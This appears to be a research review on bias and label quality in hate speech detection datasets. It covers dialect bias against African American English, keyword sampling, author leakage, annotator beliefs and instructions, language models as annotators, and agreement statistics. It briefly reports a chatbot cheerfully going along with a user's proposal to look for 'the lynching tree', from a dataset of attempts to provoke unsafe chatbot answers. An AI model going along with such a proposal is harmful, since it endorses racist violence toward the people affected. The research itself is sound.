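Using activists as annotators did not prevent a gap in how classifiers labelled Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets. The only label that a classifier gave significantly more often to white-aligned tweets was Waseem and Hovy's "racism", which it gave to 0.3% of them and 0.1% of Black-aligned tweets. Most of the racist examples in that dataset are anti-Muslim, so the classifier had few examples of anti-Black racism to learn from.

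Davidson and colleagues added the keyword comparisons because the two groups use some words at very different rates. The n-word ending in "a" appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets that contain the same word, most of the ratios are closer to 1, and a few are below 1.

The classifiers trained on the 2017 and Founta datasets gave one of their two harmful labels to about 99% or more of the tweets with either word, in both groups. A platform that removed every tweet with a harmful label would therefore treat users of these words almost identically, whatever their dialect. But the two words can account for at most about a quarter of the overall gap, because they appear in no more than 4% of Black-aligned tweets, while harmful labels are about 14 percentage points more common in Black-aligned tweets than in white-aligned ones.

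### What could explain the gap

The roughly twofold gap in the 2019 audits does not prove bias by itself, because even a perfect classifier flags one group more often if that group posts more abuse. Biased labels could also produce the gap, as could the way the dataset builders collected posts or mistakes by the dialect detector.

Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects, and acknowledged that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms. The assumption is, if anything, cautious for racist speech, since Davidson and colleagues expected more of it in white-aligned tweets. It is less secure for "offensive" language. If speakers of one dialect use a swear word more often in friendly conversation, a rule that counts all swearing as offensive will bias the labels against that dialect, even if annotators apply it consistently.

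The dialect detector's estimates correlated only weakly (0.21) with self-reported race, partly because many Black Americans do not tweet in AAE and some other people do. Random errors by the detector would mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller, but systematic errors could make it look larger. For example, if the detector treats a swear word as evidence of AAE, it will put more profane tweets in the AAE group. The survey participants reported their own race, and their tweets still showed a ratio of about 1.5. Detector error therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although only 374 of the participants were Black.

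Later studies do not always provide independent confirmation. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) and *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) both relied on the Blodgett model, so they share its errors. The 2020 paper reports no known dataset labelled for both toxicity and AAE. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* recommends using human dialect labels, or methods that need no dialect labels, instead of automatic detectors.

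Some study designs separate the explanations better than others:

| Design | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare flag rates by inferred dialect | Chance | Labels, sampling, content and detector error |
| Compare flag rates by self-reported race | Detector error | Labels, sampling and content |
| Compare only posts with the same keyword | Different use of that word | Other words and the meaning of the posts |
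| Show annotators the same post with and without its dialect | Differences in content | How much of the gap in an existing dataset comes from labels |
| Score the same content in two dialects | Differences in content and detector error | Whether the bias came from labels or sampling |

Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet in African American English (AAE) offensive when told its dialect. This is direct evidence that some of the bias against AAE comes from the labels.

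Later audits tried to control for content more fully. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) used a statistical method to group the Founta dataset's tweets by subject. This can show whether the gap is concentrated in particular subjects, but the dialect estimates again came from the Blodgett model. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende (2024) compared six toxicity and sentiment tools on YouTube comments, tweets and two collections of spoken interviews. Most of the tools were still biased against AAE expressions, even with controls for grammar, word type and meaning.

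The clearest recent evidence comes from *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), which tested language models on texts with the same content in AAE and in Standard American English. All the models rated the AAE versions as more toxic, angrier, less educated and less professional. Because researchers increasingly use such models as annotators, the bias can pass into new datasets even if no human annotator shares it.

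Tests that use matched texts depend on the quality of the translation between dialects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that AAE generated from standard English understates the effects of real dialect. The study instead started with real AAE tweets and translated them into standard English and back, and three native speakers helped check the results. It used the texts to test which dialect language models prefer, but the same texts would also suit a test of hate speech classifiers.

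This evidence makes it unlikely that differences in content explain the whole gap, but it does not show how much of the doubling in 2019 came from labels and how much from sampling. To find out, researchers would need a random sample of posts by people who report their own dialect, with labels from speakers of that dialect.

### What a keyword search puts into a dataset

Keyword searches can over-represent a dialect by accident. The 2017 dataset started from thousands of Hatebase terms, but a few terms common in AAE appeared on Twitter much more often than the rest. The search therefore returned a disproportionate number of AAE tweets, according to Davidson and colleagues.

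Searches also distort the range of subjects in a dataset. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, noticed that classifiers did surprisingly well on the Waseem and Hovy dataset, given that fewer than half of its abusive tweets contained a word from a list of abusive terms. Their own classifier had an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100, averaged over the abusive and non-abusive classes. F1 combines precision with the share of abuse caught and is high only if both are high.

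The explanation was that Waseem and Hovy's search had returned many sexist tweets about female sports commentators, and the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "announcer" and "football". Wiegand and colleagues collected 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. Removing 25 such topic words from the dataset lowered the F1 score to 74.7, while removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3.

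The same process can produce target bias. In Warner and Hirschberg's dataset, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, and "Hollywood" was among the most predictive words because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the media. In a dataset of Facebook posts, even common Arabic names were associated with abuse.

Dataset builders can reduce the problem by starting with a random sample and adding posts that are more likely to be abusive, such as those by users whom moderators have blocked for personal attacks. Classifiers trained on the Founta dataset and on a Wikipedia dataset, both collected in roughly this way, had F1 scores of about 85 when tested on each other's data. A classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored between 53 and 62 on the other five datasets. The datasets also differ in platform and in how much of the abuse is implicit, so sampling may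 not explain the whole difference. For an existing dataset, Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random posts that contain the over-represented words. For example, most of the added tweets about football would be harmless, which would weaken the link between football and abuse.

### When a few people write most of the hate

In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can therefore do well on this data by recognising a few people's favourite subjects and style instead of hate speech.

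Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, calculated that a program that recognised just two authors and labelled everyone else's tweets as harmless would reach an F1 score of 87. They also re-examined two neural systems with published scores above 90 and found that both systems' developers had let test data leak into training. Badjatiya and colleagues had derived numerical representations of words from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar had duplicated the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets.

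| Average F1 score over all classes | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Test data kept out of training | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No author in both training and test data | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Tested on a different Twitter dataset | 47.5 | 47.2 |

Racism and sexism are separate classes in the first two rows and combined in the last two, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Even so, both systems missed most of the hateful tweets by new authors, 85% for the first system and 96.5% for the second.

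As a remedy, Arango and colleagues limited each author to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from the 2017 dataset. On the different Twitter dataset, the F1 score for hateful tweets rose from 21 to 53 for the first system and from 22 to 62 for the second, but both systems also produced many more false positives. The first system caught 64% of hateful tweets instead of 12.5%, while its false positive rate rose from 4% to 58%. The second system's false positive rate rose from 6.5% to 67.5%. The new training data also contained a larger share of hateful tweets, which may partly explain why the systems flagged more tweets. Limiting the number of tweets per author makes a test more trustworthy, but this experiment does not show that it makes a classifier ready to use.

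### Why datasets cannot simply be pooled

Combining datasets would give developers more examples, authors and subjects, but labels with the same name often follow different rules. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compared six datasets in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*. Waseem and Hovy's guidelines count any tweet with a sexist or racial slur as hate speech, as well as some tweets that support hashtags such as #BanIslam. The 2017 dataset's definition requires an expression of hatred or an intention to insult or humiliate a group, which excludes many uses of highly offensive terms. A friendly tweet with a reclaimed slur could therefore be labelled hate speech in one dataset and not in the other, and a model trained on both would learn from contradictory labels for the same words.

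"Aggression" has a similar problem. In HatEval, a dataset about immigrants and women, it applies only to hate speech. In TRAC, a dataset of Facebook posts, it covers hostility in general and can include satire and rhetorical questions. Labels may also be inconsistent within one dataset. In the Wikipedia data, insults and threats count as kinds of toxicity, yet 301 comments labelled "insult" and 22 labelled "threat" are not labelled "toxic".

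Fortuna and colleagues also compared the language of the posts under each label, using numerical representations of the words. Tweets with Waseem and Hovy's "sexism" label were closer to the Wikipedia dataset's toxic comments than to tweets in a misogyny dataset. This method cannot isolate the effect of definitions, because the language also depends on the platform and the search terms. In a second test, Perspective's F1 score for hate speech varied widely between datasets. Some of that variation would occur even with identical definitions, because F1 includes precision, which depends on how common hate speech is in each dataset.

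Fortuna and colleagues recommend clearer categories and advise against inventing new names for existing concepts. Wang and colleagues are more sceptical of standardisation and argue that a definition should suit the dataset's purpose. The two positions are compatible if dataset builders describe their rules in enough detail for others to convert labels from one scheme to another. Where labels cannot be converted, as with the friendly use of a slur, someone has to relabel the posts under a single rule.

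A trained model may not follow its dataset's definition of hate speech, even when the definition is good. *DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) presents a procedure that measures how well a model reflects that definition and tries to locate the point of failure. They applied it to six popular datasets and found gaps. Wang and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier review of 492 datasets, where the groups covered by a definition often differed from those in the labelled posts and those that trained models could detect. For instance, a dataset may define hate speech to include attacks on disabled people but contain hardly any examples of them.

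### Languages and countries

In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed hate speech datasets in eight languages and found that English had become steadily less dominant. Within the English datasets, however, tweets from the United States and the United Kingdom were heavily over-represented compared with those countries' shares of English speakers and of social media users. Arabic and Spanish datasets also drew too heavily on a few countries. An English classifier trained on such data may miss insults specific to Nigeria or India.

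The annotators' location can matter too. Davidson and colleagues point out that 48% of the crowdworkers who labelled the Founta dataset were in Venezuela, and that its creators did not examine whether this affected the labels or whether the workers knew enough English.

Incomplete documentation makes such problems hard to find. *AtlasNLP* (2026), an audit of language datasets in general, found that only 18.2% of 13,462 dataset records explicitly named a country that the data represented. The audit therefore treats a country's absence as a gap in documentation rather than proof that no data exist.

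New datasets are filling some of the gaps. *AfriHate* (2025) covers 15 African languages, but its creators say nobody should use models built on it to remove content automatically. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) still lists a shortage of data as a problem for languages with few digital resources.

Coverage of targets is also uneven. In their representative sample of one day on Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found that hate directed at people's politics was more common than the attention it receives in academic research would suggest. Perspective often outperformed academic models on this sample, whereas earlier tests on conventional datasets had favoured the academic models.

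## Experiments on annotators: identity, beliefs and instructions

An audit of a finished dataset can show that its labels are skewed, but rarely why. Experiments on annotators get closer to the cause by changing one thing, such as the instructions, and comparing the resulting labels. However, researchers cannot randomly assign race or beliefs, so studies of annotators' identities are surveys, and the groups they compare may also differ in other ways.

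### Telling annotators about dialect

In their 2019 experiment on dialect, Sap and colleagues collected five ratings of each of 1,351 tweets from the 2017 and Founta datasets in each of three conditions. A control group of 110 crowdworkers saw only the tweet. Another 143 workers also saw an automatic estimate of its dialect, and another 81 saw the author's likely race. All the workers answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

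| AAE tweets marked "yes" | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the worker | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Counting "maybe" as half a "yes", every reduction was statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%.

Besides naming a dialect or a race, the extra instructions told workers that certain words, including the n-word ending in "a", are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Workers may have followed this hint, or tried not to seem prejudiced, which Sap and colleagues acknowledge as a possibility. Someone running a labelling project may not mind which it was, since the hint is correct. A more practical worry is that the experiment had no independent standard for which AAE tweets were abusive, so it cannot show whether the extra information also led workers to excuse real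 abuse.

### Which beliefs predict which ratings

About three-quarters of those workers were white, and a different group of annotators might not have needed the hint. In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five contained swearwords but attacked nobody. Participants then answered questions about their politics and beliefs. The "racist beliefs" scale, for example, measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

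The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A dash means that the study reported no clear association.

| Annotator's beliefs | Anti-Black posts rated racist | AAE posts rated racist | Vulgar posts rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Hate speech is harmful | 0.53 | – | – |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
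| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

The associations for anti-Black posts are strong. The correlation of −0.57 means that scores on the racist beliefs scale account for about a third of the variation in ratings. Part of this may be circular, because someone who denies that racism is a problem will see less of it in a post such as "Where is white history month?" For AAE posts, the same scale accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

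Participants' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5). Their ratings of AAE posts did not differ significantly from those of white participants, although the study included only about 83 Black participants and could have missed a small difference. Recruiting more Black annotators may therefore do less to correct dialect bias than explaining the dialect to all annotators.

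In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Conservative participants rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, and the association with racism ratings was stronger for posts containing the n-word ending in "a". Sap and colleagues suggest that some people treat any mention of race as racist.

Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with Perspective's toxicity scores. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and they call the comparison a pilot.

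### Larger and more diverse groups of raters

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 17,280 people, who each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan. Holding other characteristics constant, LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of other participants of calling a random comment toxic. If other participants had a 30% chance of doing so, theirs would be about 41%. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not. They were only 1.13 times as high for members of racial or ethnic minorities as for other participants.

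Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly. *Annotators with Attitudes* found that conservatives were more lenient towards anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing. These two tendencies could cancel out in a mixture of comments, so the results need not contradict each other.

A Google study, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), found much smaller effects. Three groups of raters labeled the same 25,500 news comments. One group identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and a control group as neither. The LGBTQ group's odds of giving a more toxic rating were only about 1.04 times the control group's, and the African American group did not differ significantly from the controls. Both groups were somewhat more likely than the controls to see identity attacks and threats.

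The instructions may partly explain the contrast with Kumar's result for LGBTQ+ participants. Goyal's raters received a definition of toxicity and first had to score at least 75% on a test, whereas Kumar's participants relied largely on their own idea of what "toxic" meant. The two studies also used different comments, so this explanation is only plausible.

Small average differences can hide larger ones on particular comments. On about 12% of comments, each specialised group's average rating was at least one point away from the controls' on a four-point scale, sometimes above and sometimes below. Of these comments, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the groups agreed exactly. But each average came from only five people, and two random groups of five would sometimes differ by that much too. Goyal and colleagues did not report how often that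 would happen.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), by Google researchers and academic colleagues, presents a dataset with many more ratings per item. In its most balanced part, 123 people in the United States, recruited across several ethnic and age groups, all rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. A conversation counted as unsafe if a rater saw any of several problems, including hate, misinformation and political bias, so the results apply only indirectly to hate speech.

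Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe an exchange in which a chatbot cheerfully went along with a user who proposed looking for "the lynching tree". Seventy percent of Black raters called the exchange unsafe, but only 36% of white raters did. A majority vote among three raters from this pool would have labelled it unsafe nearly 80% of the time if all three were Black, and about 30% if all three were white.

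That example is not typical. Across the whole dataset, which also includes 990 conversations rated by people in India and the United States, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race alone for the main groups. Combinations of race and gender mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. The statistical model did not include the rater's country, so the result for South Asian women may partly reflect living in India. Some groups were also very small, and only ten raters were Indigenous.

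The measured effect of annotators' personal characteristics also depends on the statistical method. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four datasets of harmful language. In one, 262 people each rated the offensiveness of about 50 comments from a set of 1,500 Reddit comments. An analysis that ignores who gave each rating treats 50 ratings by one unusually strict woman as 50 separate pieces of evidence about women. When Maurer and colleagues gave each annotator a separate baseline, no personal characteristic had a clear effect by itself in that dataset or in another of hate speech ratings. Their method pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so the result does not rule out such effects.

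Some effects appeared only for particular kinds of text. In the Reddit data, for example, hateful words influenced the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger annotators. The patterns varied considerably between datasets, so a demographic difference found in one dataset is a poor basis for correcting the labels in another.

### How the screen and the wording change labels

Instructions are easier to study than identity because researchers can assign them at random. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) took 3,000 tweets from the 2017 dataset and assigned 917 paid annotators in the United States to one of five versions of the labelling task. All annotators received the same definitions, and each tweet got three annotations in every version. They then trained separate BERT models on the labels from each version and tested them on labels from all five.

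The last two columns of the table give balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive labels and the share of negative labels that a model predicts correctly.

| Version of the task | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 70.4% | 79.2% |
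| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 68.1% | 80.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 33.5% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 69.6% | 79.4% |

Changing the layout alone raised the share of hate speech labels by as much as a quarter. The single-screen layout, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks, produced the fewest "hate speech" and "offensive" labels. Annotators who rated every tweet for hate speech first gave fewer "offensive" labels than those who rated offensiveness first, perhaps partly because they were tired by the second question.

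The effect on the models was smaller, with accuracy varying by about two to three percentage points. Models did no better when tested on labels from the version they were trained on. A developer comparing two datasets could still mistake a difference in screen design for a difference in how hateful the posts are.

The word used in the question also matters. Before their main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". Of the 225 valid responses, 21% of those about "offensive" mentioned profanity, compared with 12% of those about "hateful". An annotator asked to choose between "offensive" and "not offensive" is therefore more likely to penalise harmless swearing than one asked whether a comment is "hateful".

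A definition can reduce this ambiguity without removing disagreement. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues cite work by Ross and colleagues in which annotators who were given a definition of hate speech still disagreed widely. Experts can disagree too. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three experts judged whether 100 posts from the HatEval dataset were prosecutable under Greek, Italian and UK law. They disagreed, for example, over whether a post might incite violence. They also found posts that could lead to a lawsuit for insult or defamation but not to a prosecution for hate speech.

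Definitions affect language models too. *xList-Hate* (2026) describes earlier research in which changing parts of the definition substantially altered the models' predictions.

### Whose judgements language models resemble

A language model can agree with human labels most of the time and still err mostly in one direction. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared labels from OpenAI's gpt-5-mini with human labels on about 7,800 texts generated by language models, and found that they matched in 86.4% of cases. Where they differed, gpt-5-mini was usually stricter. It labelled 748 texts hateful that people had considered acceptable, while the reverse happened 270 times.

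A model's errors may also depend on who seems to be speaking. Besides the bias against AAE, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* found that 18 of 19 models rated texts with names associated with Black people as more aggressive. Human annotators in the priming experiment became more lenient when they learned an author's likely race, but unlike a model that sees only a name, they were also told why it mattered.

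Some researchers try to obtain a group's perspective by giving the model a persona, a description of a person whose judgement it should imitate. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), for instance, proposes labelling posts about Muslims with both a Muslim and a Catholic persona. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), even changing the persona's personality type changed a model's hate speech labels.

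Giving a model a persona does not necessarily make its labels match those of real people. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, found that models with personas were biased, but in significantly different ways from human annotators. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025), the personas given to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, did not correspond directly to individual annotators, although some resembled clusters of them.

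The human data used for comparison can also be misleading. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) uses a dataset in which Hispanic women marked 65% of their examples as offensive and Asian men 37%. But white women rated about 32,000 examples and Asian men about 4,500, so the groups did not all see the same posts, and a persona that reproduced the gap might be reproducing a difference between posts. Broad categories can hide differences between annotators. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compares models with white and non-white annotators. This division would group the South Asian and East Asian women in DICES together, even though their ratings diverged in opposite directions.

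Newer prompts ask the model to predict how a group would react rather than to pretend to be a typical member. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) asks the model what percentage of a group would call a comment toxic, which allows for disagreement within the group. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), the model first predicts how a broad pool of annotators would react, then whether a particular group would find the post more offensive, less offensive or about the same. The prompt presents "about the same" as the expected answer unless there is a reason to choose another.

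These results do not identify a human group whose judgements language models consistently share. They are a reason not to replace annotators from a group with a model persona, at least until someone has compared the two on the same posts. Most of the comparisons are in English. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tests 17 models in Bangla, but its human study covers only 100 samples.

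### Why a rating is not a removal decision

Most of these studies ask people for their opinions, while moderators have to apply rules. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, participants personally wanted to avoid only 37% of the comments they rated at least slightly toxic. In 70% of the cases where they wanted to avoid a comment, they also thought it should be banned for everyone. They therefore wanted both for only about a quarter of the comments they considered toxic. Three in ten participants would not have removed any comment they saw. A platform that removed everything its annotators called toxic would be much stricter than the annotators.

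Experts can be stricter than a crowd. In DICES, the label from a trust and safety expert differed from the crowd's majority label for 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts' job includes writing the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have applied rules that the crowd did not know.

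For their representative Twitter sample, Tonneau and colleagues used a method closer to content moderation. They trained annotators on 100 practice posts and told them to follow detailed guidelines strictly. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but most decisions were probably easy because fewer than 1% of the tweets were hateful. There was also no comparison group that gave personal opinions on the same tweets, so it is unclear how much the guidelines helped.

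Paid online workers also only partly represent the people a platform affects. Kumar and colleagues, for example, recruited only US residents with high approval ratings from earlier tasks. Many workers in these studies judged isolated posts by strangers, whereas someone who receives one of those posts as a reply may know its author and remember earlier abuse.

### Error or legitimate disagreement

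Differences between groups of annotators can be read as errors to correct or as reasonable disagreement to preserve. The first reading fits many harmless AAE posts, because an annotator who mistakes a friendly expression for an insult has misunderstood the post, and the label should change. Careless answers are also errors, as are labels that depend on which question came first, assuming each post has a correct label. But Kern and colleagues point out that labels from different layouts could be equally valid, in which case the screen's designer has unintentionally changed what the labels measure.

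The second reading fits cases where people understand a post equally well but disagree about how much harm it does. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately write about "diversity" rather than bias and warn against assuming that differences should be removed. People's experience may also give them relevant knowledge. In a hate speech dataset analysed in *Variationist* (2024), a reclaimed slur was less closely associated with the label "hateful" among Black annotators than among most other groups. Outvoting them would discard information about how the word is used.

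But some sincere differences deserve less weight than others. People with racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, and a platform whose policy protects Black users has no obligation to average those ratings into its labels. Giving annotators the missing context and a clear rule, then asking them again, helps show why they disagree. If the gap closes, it was probably a misunderstanding. If it remains, someone has to decide whose judgement the policy should follow, which can't be settled by collecting more annotations.

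Quality control can unintentionally determine whose judgments are kept. Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one sign of unreliability, but they inspected each rater's answers before excluding anyone. An automatic filter with the same rule could remove careless workers along with the few people who recognised an insult that the others had missed.

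## Quality checks on labels and the treatment of disagreement

Before checking label quality, a project has to decide whether annotators should apply a rule or give their own opinion, because this determines which labels count as wrong.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive labelling. Prescriptive labelling gives annotators a written standard and discourages personal judgement. Descriptive labelling encourages personal judgement, so the result resembles an opinion survey. A company training a classifier to enforce its policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying which posts divide opinion needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset creators have never chosen between the two, so their labels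 neither represent a range of opinion nor follow a consistent rule.

To illustrate the difference, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets from the 2017 dataset. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement among several annotators. A value of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
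|---|---|---|
| Asked whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Asked whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement, and annotators who received it seem to have relied on their own opinions. Detailed guidelines improved agreement greatly. The experiment is good evidence that such guidelines make annotators consistent, but not that the labels were right, because people can apply a bad rule consistently.

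### Guidelines, annotators and test items

Writing detailed guidelines is therefore the best-supported step in prescriptive labelling. No guidelines cover every post, so teams usually run a pilot in which a few annotators label a small sample. Röttger and colleagues treat each disagreement at this stage as a sign that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. The team then retrains the annotators or rewrites the guidelines. Teams follow custom in deciding how many rounds to run.

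Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, describe an unusually careful project in which annotators labelled 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic for sexism against women. Each dialect had its own guidelines, with examples of eight types of sexism, five types of harmless comment about women, and pairs of similar comments with different labels. In the first pilot, eligibility depended only on where participants lived, and some of them labelled very differently from the rest. Bazaid and Zubiaga then required annotators to be citizens of the relevant country who were born there and still lived there. This rule suits a dataset about each national community's judgement, but a platform that copied it would exclude immigrants, who also use its service.

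Many projects hide test items with known answers among the posts to be labelled. The Arabic project used 450 real comments whose labels followed clearly from the guidelines, and its nine annotators each got between 95.3% and 100% of them right. The project also showed annotators 96 earlier comments a second time, and on average they repeated their first answer in 93.4% of cases. Nobody failed these checks, yet the three annotators for each dialect disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. One Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of comments sexist and another 55%.

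Test items with clear answers can catch people who click at random, but they don't show where an annotator draws the line. Using borderline posts as test items would not solve this in a descriptive project, because it would select annotators who share the designers' opinions. It is reasonable in a prescriptive project if the guidelines settle the borderline cases.

Collecting three labels per post is also largely a convention. Suppose 60% of all suitable annotators would call a post hateful. A majority vote among three of them, chosen at random, would label it hateful 65% of the time. Using five annotators would raise that only to 68%. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing the range of opinion about a post takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. A prescriptive project can collect fewer labels by requesting extra ones only where the first few differ, although this will miss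 posts that the first annotators all mislabel in the same way.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of posts on which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness shows in an example with 100 posts:

| | Annotator B: hateful | Annotator B: permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator A: hateful** | 3 | 5 |
| **Annotator A: permitted** | 5 | 87 |

The annotators agreed on 90 posts overall, but on only 3 of the 13 posts that at least one of them labeled hateful.

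Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each annotator labelled 8% of posts hateful and 92% permitted. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have chosen "hateful" for 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.6% of posts and "permitted" for 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.6%. Chance agreement is therefore 85.3%. Observed agreement was 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.32.

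Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance disagreement from all the labels pooled together. Here 16 of the 200 labels are "hateful", so two labels drawn at random would differ 14.8% of the time. The observed disagreement is 10%, which gives an alpha of about 0.32 as well. Alpha is more flexible than Cohen's kappa because it allows any number of annotators and missing labels. On a rating scale, it can also treat a gap between 1 and 2 as smaller than one between 1 and 5.

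Both values are low because hateful posts are rare. Two annotators who label almost every post "permitted" will agree most of the time by chance, so each disagreement lowers both values sharply. Suppose instead that they agreed on 45 hateful and 45 permitted posts and again split the other 10 evenly. Raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80. A team that searches for hateful posts to label can therefore report a much higher kappa than one that samples at random, even if both sets of annotators are equally careful.

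Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, is 0.88 for the same 100 posts. Its estimate of chance agreement is less sensitive to rare classes. No fixed cutoff for "good" agreement works across such different statistics and samples. Publishing the full table of labels is more informative, as is reporting agreement on the posts that at least one annotator called hateful.

High agreement does not prove that labels are valid, that is, that they capture what the project set out to measure. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, point out that annotators can agree on a biased assessment. If all of them mistake a friendly expression in African American English (AAE) for an insult, kappa rises even though the label is wrong.

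Language models can agree with one another while using a scale incoherently. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models answer ten questions, most with five possible answers, about each of several thousand comments. The models' agreement (alpha) on the question about violence was 0.76. But their answers to this question, and to those about dehumanisation and genocide, did not form an ordered scale in which each step up required a more hateful comment.

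### Settling disputes and keeping labels current

Adjudication is the process of choosing a final label when annotators disagree, whether by vote, discussion or an expert's ruling. Letting an expert decide is common, but it replaces the annotators' standard with the expert's. In the DICES data, for instance, experts chose "unsafe" much more often than the crowd. An adjudicator should find out why the annotators disagreed before choosing a label.

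Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for reasons for disagreement in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that crowdworkers labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers also highlighted the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the highlighted words in the posts on which workers split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". They measured overlap as the number of words both workers in a pair highlighted, divided by the number that either highlighted. It averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one.

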